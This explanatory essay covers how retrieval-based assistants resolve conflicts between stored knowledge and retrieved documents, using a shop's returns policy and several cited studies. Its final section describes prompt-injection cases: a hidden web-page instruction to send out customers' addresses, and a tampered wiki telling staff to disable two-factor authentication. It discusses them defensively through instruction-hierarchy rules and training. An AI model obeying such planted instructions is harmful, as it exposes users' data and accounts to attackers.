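The most reassuring results come from cases where the model had a firm wrong answer and the document was right, as with the shop's current policy. SPARK left the average score in these cases unchanged, and the version of Knowledgeable-R1 that Li and colleagues trained scored only 0.1 points below the untrained model. In Lin and colleagues' own experiments, Knowledgeable-R1 did slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on one set of multi-step questions of this kind (69.1% against 72.2%) and slightly better on single-step ones (73.1% against 72.0%). So making a model resist wrong documents does not inevitably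 make it override correct ones with its memory. But the shop's policy may be a harder case, because an unusual return period may not fit with the rest of what the model knows, as a passage that correctly names a racing circuit's province does.

Knowledgeable-R1's results are less favourable on altered ConFiQA passages, where Li and colleagues describe following the document as correct. On single-step questions, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% with an ordinary prompt and 19.4% after training with Knowledgeable-R1. On two sets of multi-step questions, its scores fell from 18.5% to 14.7% and from 21.3% to 20.8%. These falls would be expected if training against false facts also made a model ignore documents it should follow. However, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B showed no such fall, and its scores rose by up to one point.

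The ConFiQA result is hard to interpret because even the untrained models scored low. Models usually follow a single fluent passage, so a test of following documents should produce much higher scores. Exact matching may have rejected many answers that were right but worded differently. Or the scoring may have rewarded the true answer, in which case the drop in scores would reflect a failure to resist false passages and would provide no evidence about local rules.

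In their work on TCR, Ye and colleagues found that the model replaced its own answer with the document's about 42% of the time when self-answerability, its estimated ability to answer from memory, was below 0.3, and only 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. Some of the documents were irrelevant or conflicting, so the model may often have been right to keep its own answer. They suggest trusting memory when the score is above 0.7, but the score depends only on the question. "How long do I have to return shoes?" looks easy to answer from general knowledge, so an assistant following this rule could ignore the shop's policy without considering where the page came from.

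The five-step prompt has a similar gap. Its fourth step wouldn't help in choosing between the policy's 14-day limit and the 30 days the model remembers, because neither violates history or science. A step for identifying who sets the rule would be more useful.

Training can teach a model something about where a rule applies, as the paired prompts in *When Context Misleads* did for Qwen3-14B. But the questions in those prompts were explicitly about the real world. A customer who asks how long they have to return a pair of shoes doesn't mention that the shop sets the limit, so the system has to give the model that information along with the page.

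## What should a system do when its sources disagree?

An assistant that knows the shop sets its own return limit will still meet disagreements that nobody planned for. It can respond to them in six ways:

| Response | When it is right | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the document | The document is in force and comes from whoever sets the rule | The current policy gives 14 days |
| Keep the stored answer | The question is about general knowledge and the document is weak | A forum post recommends washing leather boots at 90°C |
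| Report both | Each answer is right in some circumstances, or experts really disagree | The limit is 30 days for shoes bought before January and 14 days for later ones |
| Search further | A missing fact would settle the matter and is probably in the files | The two policies have no dates, but a staff notice may show which one applies |
| Abstain | The evidence is missing and a guess could do harm | The search finds only pages about gift cards |
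| Ask a person | Only that person has the information or the authority | The customer wants a refund above £100, which a manager must approve |

### Weighing memory against a document

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when to prefer the document. Suppose the model's stored answer is right with probability $m$ and the document with probability $d$. Assume also that exactly one of them is right and that their errors are independent. Then

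$$\Pr(\text{memory right})=\frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d)+(1-m)d}$$

Suppose the model's memory is right 90% of the time and the document 80%, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and exactly one is right, the system should go with memory, which has a probability of 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, of being right. If the question is about a local rule, for which memory is right only 30% of the time, the system should go with the document, which has a probability of 0.56/0.62, or about 90%, of being right.

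The document is equally reliable in both cases, and the model may be equally confident in "30 days". But its confidence comes from what is usual across thousands of shops, which is weak evidence about any one of them. The models in Wu and colleagues' study relied less on a document when they were more confident in their remembered answer. That helps with general knowledge but does harm when the question is about one organisation.

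Both sources can be wrong, which happens 14% of the time in the local-rule example. If the two wrong answers always differ, the document is right in only 74% of disagreements, and neither source is right in 18%. A system that only chooses between the two answers will get that 18% wrong, which is a reason to search further or ask someone.

Whether to answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, and not answering does neither. Answering is then worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above $k/(1+k)$. At 69%, the assistant should answer if $k$ is below about 2.2, and at 90%, if $k$ is below about 9. At 69%, it could reasonably give advice on cleaning suede, but it shouldn't issue a refund it can't reverse.

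### Matching the answer to the kind of conflict

When the documents disagree with one another, the right response depends on why. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected 458 questions from existing sets and ran each through Google Search, keeping 9.2 results per question on average. Two annotators with linguistic training sorted each question by the kind of conflict in its results, and a third reviewed their decision. The researchers also specified how a model should respond to each kind. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, responded in that way with an ordinary prompt, after first predicting the type of conflict, and when given the true type:

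| Type of conflict | Questions | Right response | Ordinary prompt | Predicted type | True type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | Answer directly, without hedging | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers without presenting a debate | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
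| Outdated information or misinformation | 67 | Give the current or reliable answer | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement from predicting the type of conflict came from questions on which opinions differ. Without this step, Gemini often gave only one view or leaned heavily towards it. When the sources agreed, predicting the type made the answers slightly worse, perhaps because a model looking for conflicts sometimes wrongly identifies one.

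For outdated information and misinformation, the group closest to the shop's two policies, even the true type added only 6 points. Gemini's answers usually contained the correct fact (about 91% of the time on questions with a single answer), so many of the failures came from how it presented that fact. One response to a question about how many people had visited the International Space Station gave two old figures as though the sources disagreed. A better response gave the latest figure with its date and described the others as older. Similarly, a customer needs to hear "14 days" without being told that other sources say 30.

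Models were also poor at identifying the type of conflict. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%. A language model graded the responses, and its grades matched human judgments on 89% of a sample of 100.

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) also tests how well systems predict the type of conflict. It uses the same questions and reports macro-F1, which weights every type equally. Only five of the questions involve misinformation, and four of those are in the test set, so four questions determine a fifth of the score. With so few cases, the collection is a poor test of how well a system recognises false pages. Cattan and colleagues suggest that misinformation was rare because search engines already demote it.

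The five types also don't account for a source's authority. The emailed proposal for a 21-day limit is newer than the policy, so it isn't outdated, and someone did propose it, so it isn't false.

### Deciding whether there is enough to answer

Before choosing between answers, a system can check whether its documents support any answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define a context as sufficient if it contains the information needed to give a plausible, definite answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can apply the test without knowing the right answer. But the old returns policy alone also counts as sufficient context for the answer "30 days".

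If both policies are retrieved without dates, the context is insufficient because it supports two answers with no way to choose between them. Adding the line "replaced in January" to the old policy makes the context sufficient. The check can therefore detect an unresolved conflict but not an outdated index. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the definition of sufficient context correctly to 93% of 115 difficult, human-labelled examples.

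Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when they had documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since documents can provide the answers. But when the documents didn't provide enough information, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained.

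Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would also discard many correct answers, because the leading models were right in 35% to 62% of those cases. Sometimes they knew the fact already, and sometimes they filled in one missing step or guessed correctly between two options. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a small statistical model to predict errors from two signals: whether the context was sufficient, and how confident the language model said it was. The system answers only when the predicted risk is below a threshold, which the developer sets by weighing two quantities:

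$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}}\qquad\qquad\text{selective accuracy}=\frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and usually raises selective accuracy. On HotpotQA, combining the sufficiency signal with confidence raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's selective accuracy by more than 5% over confidence alone when the model answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma 27B gained more than 10% at the strictest thresholds. On Musique, a harder set of multi-step questions, adding the sufficiency signal did not improve Gemma's selective accuracy.

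A shop should set different thresholds for different questions. Joren and colleagues count a correct answer from memory as a success, which is reasonable for a question about leather care. For a question about the shop's own rules, a correct guess is still a grounding failure, and the model's confidence may only reflect what other shops do. The assistant should answer those questions only when the context is sufficient. If it isn't, the same check can trigger another search, though Pagadala and colleagues' experiments suggest this helps only if the agent opens and reads the decisive passage.

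The models in that study date from 2024, but abstention remains difficult. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), researchers gave small models five passages per question and told them to abstain if the evidence was missing or misleading. They created the misleading evidence by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Prompting failed in this condition. Joren and colleagues' check would probably miss the altered passages too, since they can still support a definite answer.

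Two of the five methods in that experiment also used the model's closed-book answer, the one it gives without documents, for comparison. This can expose a false passage about something the model knows. But the shop's real policy also contradicts the closed-book answer, so an assistant that abstained whenever the two disagreed would refuse to give the 14-day limit.

Findings by Miao and colleagues at China Mobile suggest that written instructions help more with conflicts than with gaps. They give two examples of instructions a company might write: cite both reports if the audit and management versions conflict, and state "Data Unavailable" instead of estimating. Each specifies a situation and a response, which makes it easier to follow than a general request to be careful.

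### What the model can't work out from the text

Most of the shop's conflicts would disappear if the assistant knew a few facts that the documents seldom contain. For each document, whoever builds the system can record:

- the dates on which it takes effect and lapses, which may differ from the date when someone last saved the file
- links to the version it replaced and the version that replaced it
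- its owner, and whether it is a policy, a draft, a proposal or a comment
- the customers, products and places it covers.

The dates allow ordinary software to choose the right version before the model reads anything. If $t$ is the date of purchase, the system keeps the policy for which

$$\text{start}\le t<\text{end}$$

For shoes bought in December, this selects the 30-day policy, whereas sorting by date would select the 14-day one. If the customer hasn't said when they bought the shoes, the assistant can ask or give both limits with their dates.

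Dates don't settle every conflict, so the builder also needs to state an order of precedence. The shop might put consumer law first, then the owner's written exceptions, then the policy in force, then staff notes, and give proposals no weight. Under this order, the owner's chat message can extend the limit for gifts, while the 21-day email changes nothing. A model can't reliably infer such an order, because another shop might reasonably forbid policy changes by chat.

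Shams measured how much status and year labels help a search to rank the current LayerRAG-Bench policies above the superseded ones. The table shows how often the required document ranked first:

| Information used to rank documents | Accurate labels | Conflicting evidence | Corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 52.9% | 39.2% | 52.9% |
| Words, status and year | 97.5% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
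| Words, status, year and a guess at the department | 89.6% | 50.8% | 55.4% |

When the search used only words, it did little better than picking one of the two versions at random. Accurate labels almost solved the problem. Corrupted labels removed nearly all of that benefit, though the search still did no worse than with words alone. Someone at the shop therefore has to keep the labels up to date, because an old policy still marked "current" is no easier to spot than one with no label.

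Guessing the department from the wording of the question made the ranking worse. The guess was right for 88 tasks and wrong for 14, and for the other 138 the wording gave no clear result. One question appeared word for word in both the returns and the legal tasks, with different correct answers. A search using only the question's text could not distinguish the two tasks, so the system has to know which department the question concerns.

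These figures probably overstate what labels would achieve in a real archive, where one policy may have many drafts and partial amendments. The ranking also favours the current version every time, which would be wrong for the December customer.

Shams did not vary the owner or authority of a document, so the evidence on authority is less direct. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a rule for weighing sources and Tian and colleagues' experiment with status labels suggest that models use this kind of information better when it is explicit, but neither used a company's own order of precedence.

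### Evidence and instructions

An assistant can use a retrieved page as evidence for a claim or as an instruction to act on. For example, "Customers have 14 days" is evidence about the return limit, while "Get a manager's approval for refunds above £100" is an instruction. A page on the open web might also contain a hidden instruction to send out customers' addresses. Such an attempt to command a model through its input is called prompt injection.

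OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. Its fixed rules come first, then instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user, then defaults that context can override. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version updates this chain of command, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with an earlier version and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

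The ranking determines which commands a model should obey, not which facts it should believe, so "no authority" is no reason to doubt that the limit is 14 days. But the shop does want the assistant to obey the approval rule, so the developer can add a line to the prompt such as "Follow the procedures in the returns manual." The line should name that manual rather than retrieved documents in general, or a web page could acquire the same authority.

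Under the 2025 text, a later message also overrides an earlier one of equal rank. The last page a search returns may be the oldest, so this rule won't reliably settle conflicts between documents, and the shop still needs its own order of precedence.

A model may need to check with the user before following a page, even when the user has delegated authority to it. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has changed them to tell staff to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should point out that this contradicts normal practice and ask for confirmation.

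Memory override also comes from comparing a document with normal practice, so the shop's assistant shouldn't question every unusual rule. The wiki's instructions are worth questioning because they could do serious damage and asking takes little effort. A 14-day limit is just less common than a 30-day one, so the assistant should apply it without asking.

The 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds guidance on using context, including files, memories and tool results. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should weigh the usefulness of such information against the risk that it is out of date, misread or meant for a different audience. When something is unclear or an action would be expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask.

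Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* also describes an example in which a user has authorised an agent to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000. If the bank details on an invoice have changed, the agent must stop and check. The newest document deserves the least trust here, because a fraudster would send changed bank details. Trusting the latest version may suit the returns policy, but it would be dangerous for payments.

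In another of the new examples, a user asks for a chicken pad thai, and an email about a previous order mentions the user's severe peanut allergy. The recommended response is to mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note, instead of ignoring it or adding the note unasked. The email is evidence about what the user needs, but it isn't an instruction about this order. thezvi accepts the general point but finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts.

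OpenAI also trains models to respect the hierarchy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* describes IH-Challenge, a set of simple tasks with conflicting instructions that a program can grade. After training on it, OpenAI's internal model GPT-5 Mini-R was better at resisting malicious commands hidden in tool output. This kind of training teaches a model which instructions to follow, but a model that rejects every hidden command could still believe a false page about the return limit.

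OpenAI acknowledges in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that current models do not yet fully follow the updated guidelines. A shop that requires a manager to approve large refunds should therefore also enforce that rule in its payment software, where a model that misreads a document can't override it.
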